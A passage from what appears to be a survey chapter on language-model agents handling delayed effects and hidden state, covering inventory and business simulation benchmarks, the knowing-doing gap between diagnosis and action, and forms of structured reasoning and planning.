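where s is the ordinary state and a₁ to aₘ are the pending actions. The next enlarged state depends only on this one and the new action: the oldest pending action takes effect, the others move up one place, and the new action joins the list. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a policy acting on the enlarged state without delay produces the same rewards as it would in the original environment with the delay. The same repair works for late observations of a fixed age. The agent then combines the last state it saw with the actions it has taken since, as *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) describes.

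In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the enlarged state space has |S| × |A|ᵐ members. If the shopkeeper can order from 0 to 60 bags, each pending order has 61 possible values. With a three-week delivery time, two orders are pending when the agent decides, which multiplies the number of states by 3,721. With a six-week delivery time, five orders are pending, and the multiplier is about 845 million.

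This growth is a serious obstacle for methods that calculate a value for every state, but it matters much less for a language-model agent, which only has to read a list of two or five numbers. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, represents goods in transit as such a list. Forgetting a pending order is therefore a failure of attention or record-keeping rather than a result of the size of the state space.

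Sometimes even the list is unnecessary. If customers who find an empty shelf wait for the next delivery, the shop's stock three weeks from now, net of any waiting orders, will be

xₜ₊₃ = xₜ + qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₁ + qₜ − (Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁ + Dₜ₊₂).

The choice of qₜ depends only on the sum of the stock and the pending orders, so the agent can track only that sum. The actual coffee shop loses customers who find the shelf empty, so arrival dates matter there too. If 40 bags arrive next week instead of in two weeks, the shop makes sales it would otherwise lose.

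### Ordering the same shortfall three times

Suppose a shop sells exactly 40 bags a week and wants 150 on the shelf after each Monday delivery. It normally orders 40 a week to replace what it sells, and delivery takes three weeks. This Monday it has 130, so it is 20 short.

A buyer who ignores goods in transit sees that the shelf is 20 bags short and adds 20 to the usual order. The next Monday the shelf is still 20 short, so the buyer adds 20 more, and another 20 the week after. By the time the first delivery arrives, the buyer has ordered 60 extra bags to fill a gap of 20. A buyer who counts the goods in transit adds 20 once and then returns to the usual order.

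| Week | Shelf, transit ignored | Order | Shelf, transit counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 60 | 130 | 60 |
| 2 | 130 | 60 | 130 | 40 |
| 3 | 130 | 60 | 130 | 40 |
| 4 | 150 | 40 | 150 | 40 |
| 5 | 170 | 20 | 150 | 40 |
| 6 | 190 | 0 | 150 | 40 |
| 7 | 190 | 0 | 150 | 40 |
| 8 | 170 | 20 | 150 | 40 |
| 9 | 130 | 60 | 150 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 150 | 40 |
| 11 | 70 | 120 | 150 | 40 |

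In weeks 6 and 7 the careless buyer orders nothing, still without counting the bags on their way. By week 11 the surplus has become a shortage of 80 bags, even though demand never changed. The swings grow because each correction is too large and arrives too late.

Most buyers fall between these extremes. Let w be the share of the goods in transit that a buyer takes into account. Each week's extra order is then

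extra order = shortfall on the shelf − w × extra bags in transit.

With w = 0 the buyer orders 60 extra bags in three weeks, and with w = 1 the buyer orders 20.

### The beer game, with people and with models

People make this mistake too. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next one up the chain, and orders and shipments both take time to arrive. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analyzed 11 games with 44 players. Customers wanted four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on, but only the retailers saw this. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

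Sterman fitted a rule like the one above to each player's orders and found an average w of 0.34. In the coffee example, a buyer with this value would order about 42 extra bags instead of 20. One factory player ignored the goods in transit entirely, raised orders from four cases to 50, and ended up with 69 in stock. The players couldn't directly work out the current delivery time, which grew whenever a supplier ran out. But each had a written record of their own orders, so missing information doesn't explain why so many ordered again.

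After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer demand. Most drew it rising steeply and then collapsing, although it had doubled once and stayed there. They blamed customers for swings that the players' own orders had caused.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, put language models in all four positions. Customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases, and each set-up ran 32 times for 20 rounds. They then estimated how much a model reduced its next order for each extra case on the shelf and for each extra case in transit. The two reductions should be equal. In every set-up, the models reacted less to goods in transit than to goods on the shelf, while a simple rule that tracked recent demand showed no such bias. They report the test's statistical significance but not the size of the bias, so we can't say whether it was larger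 or smaller than that of Sterman's players.

The models with more training in reasoning had lower total costs, whether each agent saw only its own stage or everyone's stock and unfilled orders.

| Model in all four positions | Cost, own stage visible | Cost, all stages visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 567 | 412 |

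Better reasoning evidently saved money without removing the bias. But when agents saw only their own stage, putting one reasoning model among three weaker ones reduced that model's own costs and raised the total, unless the model was the retailer.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with teams drawn from more than 100 students. GPT-5 mini's average costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, were 77% lower. Models can therefore mishandle delays and still outperform people, who do poorly at this game.

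Results varied widely between runs. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 over 30 runs but reached 8,644 in the worst one. Long and colleagues found that Qwen-3 4B's orders diverged more between runs as the weeks passed, even though demand was the same in every run. A slightly different early order changes the stock and the goods in transit, which then affect every later order.

More computation didn't solve this. Long and colleagues sampled 10 or 100 orders for each decision and used the most common one, but the runs varied as much as before. Similarly, more readings from the door sensor in the earlier example couldn't remove an error they all shared. Long and colleagues blame faulty ordering habits, including neglect of goods in transit, although this test alone can't identify which habit is responsible. A spending limit on each agent, which requires practically no computation, reduced GPT-5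 mini's costs by 25%.

Simply showing agents the goods in transit brought little benefit and often made the swings worse. This information makes a good decision possible, but the model still has to use the numbers correctly.

### Cooking more than one thing at a time

An agent can also use a delay to do other work, as an efficient cook cuts the lettuce while a burger patty cooks. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a kitchen simulator to test whether agents can do this. The simulator's state contains visible facts, such as whether the lettuce is cut, and a timer for every unfinished process. The timers serve the same purpose as the list of pending orders.

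In the synchronous tasks, any ingredient that needs cooking starts out cooked. In the asynchronous tasks, the agent has to cook, fry or boil ingredients while it does other work. Each set has ten recipes in ten different kitchens, and the agent must finish within 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps. GPT-4o, reasoning before each action, succeeded in 47% of the synchronous trials and 11% of the asynchronous ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

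They also overstate the effect of delay because the asynchronous recipes are longer, averaging 43 steps against 30. Results are mixed when recipes of similar length are compared. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of trials on a 24-step recipe without delays and 30% on a 27-step recipe with them. But on recipes of 36 and 37 steps, it succeeded in 50% and 40%, too small a difference to be meaningful with ten trials each.

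Just over half of the asynchronous failures came from breaking the rule that each station holds only one item, a mistake that had little to do with time. The successful trials are better evidence that agents had trouble with delays. Only one of the 11 asynchronous successes used the fewest possible steps, compared with 26 of the 47 synchronous ones, and agents often wasted steps by standing at the stove while food cooked.

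### Tracing a failure to an old decision

In YC-Bench, a start-up simulation by He and colleagues, the agent has to discover that a delayed effect exists, whereas a cook already knows that the patty is on the stove. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the workload secretly increases, and the agent usually misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee. Nothing in the simulation is random, so the agent can learn to avoid these clients if it connects each failure to its earlier choice of client. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes, so it forgets the connection unless it writes it down.

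Half of the 12 models accepted jobs from dishonest clients more often than chance. He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to failure to detect these clients. Good early choices also help later, because repeated success with the same client reduces the work on its later jobs by up to half. The best models pulled ahead after about 60 days. Use of notes was the strongest predictor of success, but with three runs per model, this may largely be because stronger models also take better notes.

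### SMB Bench: the same business with and without delayed effects

A matched comparison shows more directly what delayed effects cost an agent. Bansal and colleagues designed SMB Bench, their 90-day produce simulator, for this purpose. It has six businesses, each in three versions:

- In the normal version, short deliveries don't change what restaurant customers order later.
- In the customer-loss version, customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks.
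- The supplier-shock version adds a further problem: from day 21, the cheapest supplier delivers late and cancels orders more often.

On the first morning, all three versions look identical to the agent. The agent can protect any customer by switching on "cover", which automatically buys missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. This expense may be wasted in a normal quarter, but it can keep customers in the other two versions. The final score deducts the expected future loss from customers who have cut their orders, so an agent can't raise it by neglecting customers near the end.

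The simulator can also return to any past morning, change an order and rerun the rest of the quarter with the same random events. Researchers, unlike the agent, can therefore see what a different decision would have earned.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks, which produced 859 valid runs. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the last 14 days, allows for empty shelves and counts goods in transit. The rule involves no notes and stays the same throughout. Only three models earned more than this rule on average. The table shows those three and some of the others, with average profit per quarter and the list price of running the model.

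| Buyer | Normal | Changed versions | All tasks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 | $213 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 | $134 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 | $94 |
| Fixed rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 | $0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10,331 | $2,941 | $5,404 | $32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4,597 | −$46 | $1,501 | $70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 | $23 |
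| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 | $34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 | $2 |

A scripted buyer that follows wholesalers' practices earned $10,795 with the same information, so there was plenty of room for improvement. None of the three leading models beat the fixed rule in every run.

The fixed rule earned about $5,500 less in the changed versions than in the normal one. Earnings fell by more than that for 13 of the 16 models, even though, unlike the rule, they could adapt. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, were protecting at least 93% of their restaurant business by day 14 in the customer-loss version, and at least 77% in the normal version, where protection wasn't needed. They seem to have done well mainly because they bought insurance early, whether or not they had detected any danger.

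Other evidence also suggests that agents rarely learned about the delayed effect during a quarter. Bansal and colleagues measured how much each model increased its cover after day 14 in the customer-loss version, then subtracted its increase in normal quarters. None of the 15 models they measured showed a clear difference.

A review of the notes and reasoning from 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls, covering nine models, found 69 quarters (21.4%) in which the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had reduced orders. The agent also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 quarters (3.7% of the 323). The 3.7% somewhat understates the agents' performance, because an agent that protected every customer from the start had little to diagnose. But even in the 69 quarters in which the agent identified the cause, it acted within three days only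 17% of the time. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs and didn't act within three days in any of them.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake as Sterman's players. On day 33, it blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it didn't switch on cover until day 71. In another run, Grok 4.7 looked at eight days of records and decided to leave cover off until it saw evidence of harm. It reached the same conclusion in the normal version of that business, where it was right. But when harm takes weeks to appear, an agent that waits for evidence acts too late to prevent much of the damage.

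One Gemini 4 Argon run shows a better way to detect a delayed effect, by comparing customers the agent has covered with customers it has not. The agent covered two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. By day 10, the exposed customers had roughly halved their orders and the covered ones had not, so the agent covered the other four that morning. Both groups faced the same outside conditions, so the difference in orders made the effect of coverage clear.

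The models' notes and actions also differed in ordinary restocking. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in 50 cases that they should stock more of a product that had been running out, but they raised their orders in only eight. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes in the simulator with the intended orders, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. STOCKTAKE uses a fair reference policy to examine this gap between perception and action.

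### Training an agent on what happened later

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, to handle these effects. In an earlier attempt with a different method, they rewarded a model for each morning's onion order separately. Its scores on those orders rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. An onion order also affects delivery fees, spoilage and the cash available for other goods, and a score for one morning misses most of these effects. Another earlier attempt, which trained a model to copy the actions of profitable agents, also failed. Starting from day 60, the model stopped early in 17 of 24 runs and never beat the run it was continuing.

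The final training method relied on the simulator's ability to restore a past morning. Qwen started from a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run and finished the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward only if its final profit exceeded that of the original run, so the reward reflected the whole sequence of decisions and their later consequences. Training used 64 such attempts and cost about $606.

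They then tested the trained and untrained versions for 12 quarters each, with identical instructions, on a business that neither had seen. The trained version lost an average of $4,495 per quarter and the untrained one $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better with training, a range that includes no improvement in profit.

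The change in behavior was clearer. The trained agent switched off customers' protection once per quarter on average, down from 5.8 times, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter instead of three. However, the instructions told both versions to protect every customer from the first day. The model learned to follow this advice more consistently, but the test doesn't show that it got better at discovering delayed effects for itself. Its recognition that empty shelves hide demand barely rose, from 84.7% to 85.6%.

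The trained agent held enough stock for 0.89 days on average, but deliveries took 1.32 days. It therefore spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an instruction to keep stocks of fast-aging products small was part of the cause. Nearly 90% of the agent's emergency spending went on goods it could have bought earlier from a wholesaler on credit.

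## Correct diagnosis, wrong action: the knowing-doing gap

An agent that acts on incomplete information must work out from its observations what state the environment is probably in (*state estimation*) and choose an action given that estimate (*control*). The agents that Bansal and colleagues studied often wrote that a product was running out and then failed to order more of it, which is a failure of control rather than state estimation. Researchers call this failure to act well on a correct diagnosis a knowing-doing gap. Developers need to know which kind of failure occurred, because better evidence does little to help an agent that already understands its situation.

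### What a final score cannot show

In the coffee shop, demand doubles in week 10. Suppose one buyer doesn't notice until week 13 and then orders 40 bags. Another buyer writes in week 11 that demand has doubled, but keeps ordering 20 bags until week 13. Their orders are identical, so both shops lose 115 sales, or $1,150. A reader can't tell from the profits that the first buyer failed at state estimation and the second at control.

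Comparing the buyers with a reference policy helps only if the reference has the right information. A *privileged* reference policy uses facts hidden from the agent. If it has the whole demand schedule, it orders 40 bags in week 7 and loses nothing, so each buyer appears to have wasted $1,150. A *fair* reference policy gets the same observations as the agent, in this case the Monday reports. One that responds at the first opportunity, in week 11, still loses $750, so each buyer lost $400 more than it did.

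Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, write this split as an equation for a single decision. Let b(s) be the agent's belief that the state is s, V(s, a) the value of action a in that state, and â the action it takes. Then

Σₛ b(s) maxₐ V(s, a) − Σₛ b(s) V(s, â) = I + R,

I = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ V(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) V(s, a),

R = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) V(s, a) − Σₛ b(s) V(s, â).

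I is what the agent would gain by learning the true state before acting. R is what it loses by not choosing the best action given its own belief. Measuring the agent against a privileged reference, which knows the true state, counts both as losses.

A fair reference avoids penalizing an agent for lacking information it could not have had. Both coffee buyers still fall $400 short, one because of poor inference and the other because of poor control, so telling these failures apart also requires a record of what each buyer believed.

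*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on running a simulated supermarket for 180 days. The best model, GPT-5.5, started with 30,000 and finished with a net worth of 24,351. A privileged reference, which uses simulator data hidden from the agents, finished with 131,510. Across all models, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best-quality supplier 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to turn evidence into action. But agents can only infer a supplier's quality from returns and reviews, so they may not have known which supplier had the best quality.

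How far an agent falls short can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In the produce simulator, GPT-6 Astra finished $9,174 behind a solver with perfect foresight, but only $3,046 behind the scripted expert, which uses the same information as the agent.

### STOCKTAKE: six hidden problems and two reference policies

Deb and Krishnan built STOCKTAKE, a 26-week importing simulation, to combine a fair reference with a record of the agent's beliefs. Its six hidden processes are demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each process moves at random between normal conditions and one or more kinds of trouble.

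The agent sees only symptoms: noisy waiting times for ships at the port, a supplier scorecard that always shows a condition one level better than the truth, and canal traffic that falls by the same amount in the first week of a real closure as in a false alarm. The agent can pay for air freight, inspections or a report on the canal, or lock in the current freight rate for some weeks. It must also write a rationale with every order, which produces 26 statements of belief per run.

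A number called a seed fixes all the shocks and readings in advance, so the agent and both reference policies face the same events. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds. Twelve contain short, separate shocks, 15 combine lasting port congestion with a rise in demand, and 23 have three or more problems at once. They discarded seeds on which the two reference policies cost nearly the same, so the test is weighted toward situations in which reading the symptoms helps.

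The lower reference, called the floor, ignores every symptom. It orders enough each week to bring its stock, including goods in transit, up to

S = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units.

Here μ is average weekly demand, σ is its typical variation, L is the three-week delivery time plus the one week between orders, and z is a safety factor based on the costs of storage and missed sales. This rule avoids ordering repeatedly to cover the same shortfall, but it doesn't adjust for a blocked port.

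The upper reference runs a Bayes filter on the agent's own observations. Because the six processes are independent, it can use a separate filter for each. The processes have 24 possible conditions in total, whereas a single filter would have to track 3,840 combinations, before counting how long each condition had lasted. The policy then samples about 200 possible futures, estimates the cost of each option on a short menu, and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. Deb and Krishnan average the policy's cost over 20 runs per seed.

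An agent's skill score is its saving relative to the floor, divided by the upper reference's saving:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − reference's cost).

On seed 1, the floor cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's skill was (9101 − 8539) / (9101 − 6932) = 0.26, so it captured about a quarter of the saving that the reference made from the same symptoms. A score below zero means the agent cost more than the floor. Scores above one are possible because the reference tries only a few order sizes and does not always find the cheapest plan.

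### Similar diagnoses, different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each seed, giving them the rules of the simulation but no advice on strategy. They then used GPT-5 mini to list the problems that each rationale described as current. A problem counts as detected if the agent names it at any time after it begins. The *detection lag* is the number of weeks from the start of the problem until the agent first names it.

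| Model | Problems detected | Average lag, weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began, yet their mean skill ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two models with the lowest skill were also the quickest to name problems.

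The safer conclusion is that these two models gained little or nothing from diagnoses that helped the other two considerably, not that both were worse than a rule that ignores symptoms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a lower cost than the floor on more than half the seeds, and a few very high-cost runs made its mean worse. Winning 21 or 28 of 50 comparisons is also compatible with an even chance.

### Too little protection, and too much

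Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock on seed 1, where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24. It identified the port problem in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order to wait for conditions to improve. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. Four weeks with empty shelves cost between $660 and $823 each.

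A sea order placed in week 22 couldn't have arrived before week 25, so the decision that week didn't empty the shelves. Air freight could have brought up to 20 units the following week at $15 each, while each missed sale cost $20. The agent treated goods in transit as if they were available, whereas the players in Sterman's beer game mostly neglected the goods they had in transit.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake on seed 25, where the canal closed for only two weeks. It recognized the closure at once, and within two weeks it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered another 80 units. With the 117 units already on their way, that made nearly ten weeks of normal demand. It correctly reported the reopening in week 6, but it had already committed the money. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

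Deb and Krishnan define the *knowing-doing rate* as the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock. The rate was 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, 26% for both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 24% for Grok 4.5. A low rate isn't necessarily good, because the rate counts only stockouts and an agent can lower it by buying far more protection than it needs.

Claude Sonnet 5, one of the stronger models, also overspent. On each of the nine seeds where it had a negative skill score, its spending on air freight alone exceeded its extra cost over the floor. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was mostly paying too much to solve real problems.

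The evidence that GPT-5.4 did too little is weaker. On 63% of the seeds with quality problems, it never ordered an inspection, even though it mentioned the problems in its rationales. But skipping inspections was often sensible at the simulator's prices. A batch of 20 units with the worst defect rate, 6%, contains 1.2 bad units on average. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the bad units, each worth at most $35 in avoided repairs and lost sales, so it saves at most about $29 on average. On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, GPT-5.4 also never fixed its freight rate, but fixing the rate after the spike has begun only locks in the high price.

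### Does this locate the failure in control?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that these models fail mainly at control. The traces support this, but the measures leave several other explanations open.

The knowing-doing rate partly reflects how severe the problems were. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the problem weeks it had diagnosed and 19% of those it had missed, and the other three models show the same pattern. Diagnosing a problem correctly presumably doesn't cause a stockout. As Deb and Krishnan acknowledge, severe problems are easier to notice and harder to manage. It would be better to compare the models with how often the upper reference ran out of stock in the same weeks, but Deb and Krishnan do not report this.

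The detection figures also ignore false alarms, because Deb and Krishnan define their measures only over weeks with real trouble. An agent that named all six problems every week would detect everything with no lag, but it might waste a great deal on protection. Such indiscriminate naming could explain why the two weaker models named problems quickly yet were expensive to run, and it would be a failure of state estimation. Graders also disagreed most about the calm weeks. A second grader produced the same full list of problems for only 43% of sampled weeks, although it agreed 89% of the time on which real problems the agent had named.

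An agent that names a problem correctly also needs to estimate how severe it is and how long it will last. The upper reference gets the same observations as the models, but it also has the simulator's true probabilities, including an 85% chance that port congestion continues from one week to the next, up to a limit of eight weeks. The models received only a description in words. Claude Sonnet 5 might have kept ordering if it had known that congestion lasts about five weeks on average. The reference therefore has an unfair advantage, and part of the shortfall may reflect poor forecasts.

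The agents have less of this excuse for doing poorly relative to the floor, because the prompt gave them typical demand, delivery times and prices, which is nearly all the information the floor uses. They could have followed a similar rule and ignored the symptoms.

Each combination of model and seed is a single run, so one seed's score says little about a model's usual behavior. Averaging over 49 seeds makes the large differences between models more convincing than the 0.13 gap between the best two. (Deb and Krishnan left one seed out of the averages because the floor beat the upper reference on it.)

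Finally, a written rationale may not describe what produced the action. The model may track a problem without mentioning it, or write an explanation that had little influence on the order. Other experiments have examined the link between rationale and action more closely.

### Earlier and later tests of the gap

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known early measurement of this gap, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested Gemma2 27B on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payouts. They had the model calculate a score for each button that combines its average payout so far with a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. The calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. Even then, the model chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and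 the one with the highest score only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues credit two groups with observing such a gap in 2024.

Making the agent try every button once at the start fixed much of the problem. With this change, Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as the standard algorithm. Training smaller versions of the model on the rewards they earned also made them explore more.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined the internal activity of three open-weight models during repeated two-player games. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate the opponent's strategy from that activity. Acting optimally on the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. But the opponent's strategy could be approximated by counting past moves, and a probe given the raw game record did nearly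 as well. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models failed to use available information, but weaker evidence that they had already worked out the opponent's strategy. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether small models called a calculator only when they needed it. They counted the calculator as necessary if a model failed a problem at least once in ten attempts without it. Qwen3-8B called it unnecessarily on 38% of problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when necessary on 39%. Probes suggested that most of these errors arose after the model had internally recognized whether it needed the tool.

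Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had poker-playing agents write their estimated chance of winning, the rule they would apply, and their decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a different action from the one it had stated only 0.7% of the time. The failure more often came earlier, when it stated a decision that broke its own rule, and 99.5% of those departures were too cautious. Software that tried to extract the decision from free text reported a 26% mismatch between statement and action, mostly because it confused options the model had mentioned with the one it chose. Part of a measured knowing-doing gap can therefore be grading error.

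### What this means for reasoning aids

If an agent correctly diagnoses 86% of problems and responds well to half of those, it handles 43% of all problems. Perfect diagnosis would raise this to 50%, while responding well to every diagnosed problem would raise it to 86%. Improving diagnosis has little effect when most failures come from poor responses to correctly diagnosed problems.

The knowing-doing gap is a problem for designs that mainly supply a better belief, such as the external filter that Chattopadhayay and Halder propose. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded belief into the prompt in the two-player games, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. A filter might still help in STOCKTAKE, because it would supply probabilities and forecasts that the models' short diagnoses lack.

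Aids that help an agent act on its diagnosis have more direct support. When Wang told Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply its stated rule mechanically, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. The agent didn't necessarily play better poker, because the rule was a simple approximation that recommended raising even in some doubtful situations.

Written reasoning may also help models act on what they know. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), every task in one group required an external tool, and models often recognized this without calling one. In the standard version of Qwen3-235B, such cases exceeded those where the model called a tool without recognizing the need by 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points in the reasoning version. The two versions also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning at the moment of decision.

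Okcu and colleagues made that comparison within one model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to find a key and reach a goal in a fully visible grid. Reasoning reduced the average loss R from 0.467 to 0.268, even though probes read the agent's position less accurately afterwards. Reasoning therefore appears to have improved the choice of action without improving the estimate of the state. However, part of the apparent improvement may come from a better fit, because Okcu and colleagues inferred the values in R from the model's own actions, and those values predicted 45% of actions after reasoning but only 29% before.

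STOCKTAKE could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give some agents the filter's probabilities, others the estimated cost of each available order, and others both, and run each agent several times on the same seeds. If the cost estimates helped much more than the probabilities, control would be the likelier bottleneck. If the probabilities alone closed most of the gap, the models would have been forecasting poorly despite diagnosing correctly.

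## Structured reasoning: its forms and how far ahead to commit

An agent that understands its situation but acts badly might do better if it had to reason or plan before acting. Researchers have proposed many such steps, which can sound more different than they are. Jia and colleagues implemented a well-known reasoning agent and a planning agent, and found that their code differed only marginally. They therefore describe each design by what it adds to the model's context and when.

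### Eight ways to fetch a coin

Suppose an agent stands in the hall of a five-room house and must fetch a coin from the study. It knows the names of the rooms and where the coin is, but not how the rooms connect. In each room it can see where the doors lead. The hall opens onto the kitchen and the library, the library opens onto a landing, and the landing opens onto the study. The shortest solution takes four actions: go to the library, go to the landing, go to the study, and take the coin. This is a smaller version of a task in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

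*Direct action* adds only past actions and their results to the context. The model reads this history and names the next action. If it happens to try the library first, it needs four calls. Direct action saves the time and tokens that extra reasoning would take, but the model has to remember the goal, track its position and choose a door without writing out its reasoning.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds written reasoning by treating a thought as an extra kind of action, which changes nothing in the environment but stays in the context for later steps. In the hall, the agent might write that studies are often next to libraries and then choose the library. Thoughts like this help an agent that loses track of its goal or its progress, but Yao and colleagues found that the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

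ReAct now mostly refers to agents that reason before every action, but in the original household and shopping tasks, the model decided when to write a thought. PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, solved 71% of the household tasks in ALFWorld with the best of six ReAct prompts and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions.

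*On-demand reasoning* lets the agent decide when to think. In the design that Jia and colleagues tested, the agent writes a question, such as which door is likelier to lead to the study, and a separate model call answers it. Both then go into the context. The agent can skip reasoning when the next step is obvious, but it has to notice when it needs help, and it may never ask if it is confidently wrong.

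A *static plan* enters the context once, at the start. It helps an agent keep to its goal in a long task, but it also preserves any false beliefs the agent started with. If the agent wrongly assumes that the library leads straight to the study, it plans "library, study, take" and fails at the second move. Software can carry out such a plan without calling the model again, but in the monkey puzzles the model still chose each action with the plan in view, so it could depart from a plan that no longer made sense.

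*Replanning* replaces the old plan when an action fails or the agent asks for a new one. From the library, the agent can now plan "landing, study, take". Replanning corrects a false assumption only if the agent recognizes it as false. Otherwise, the new plan may contain the same mistake. An agent that replans too readily may also abandon a good plan after a minor setback.

*Notes* are short facts that the agent chooses to keep, such as "the library has no door to the study". Jia and colleagues' software puts them at the end of the context before every action, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Notes prevent forgetting, but they can become outdated. For example, when a box collapses in the monkey puzzles, the agent has to realize that its note of the box's height is now false and remove it.

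*Search over possible futures* compares where different actions may lead before the agent takes one. For each door in the hall, the model imagines the next few moves and scores the outcome, and software picks the door with the best score. This is meant to prevent choices that look good now but turn out badly later, but it depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly imagines a study behind the kitchen, searching further from that prediction only makes the kitchen seem like a better choice.

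In *translation into a formal problem*, the model describes the rooms, doors, actions and goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a classical planner computes the route. This removes mistakes in working out the route, because a sound planner returns only plans that are correct for the description it receives. But the description may be wrong, for instance if the model fails to update the agent's location.

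### What each form costs in the example

The following table assumes 500 tokens for the task description, 10 for an action, 40 for an observation, 20 for a note or a question, 150 for a piece of reasoning or an imagined future, and 450 for a PDDL description. The model rereads the context so far on each call. The three planning agents, including the one that uses PDDL, first guess that the library leads to the study, and software carries out their plans. The reasoning agents make a separate call for each piece of reasoning. The search agent compares two imagined futures before each move and discards them afterward. It takes the coin by direct action.

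| Form | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 4 | 2,300 | 40 |
| Reasoning before every action | 8 | 7,000 | 640 |
| On-demand reasoning, used once | 6 | 4,000 | 210 |
| One note | 5 | 2,910 | 60 |
| Static plan (fails) | 1 | 500 | 30 |
| Replanning after the failure | 2 | 1,110 | 60 |
| Search | 7 | 3,950 | 910 |
| PDDL, revised after the failure | 2 | 1,560 | 900 |

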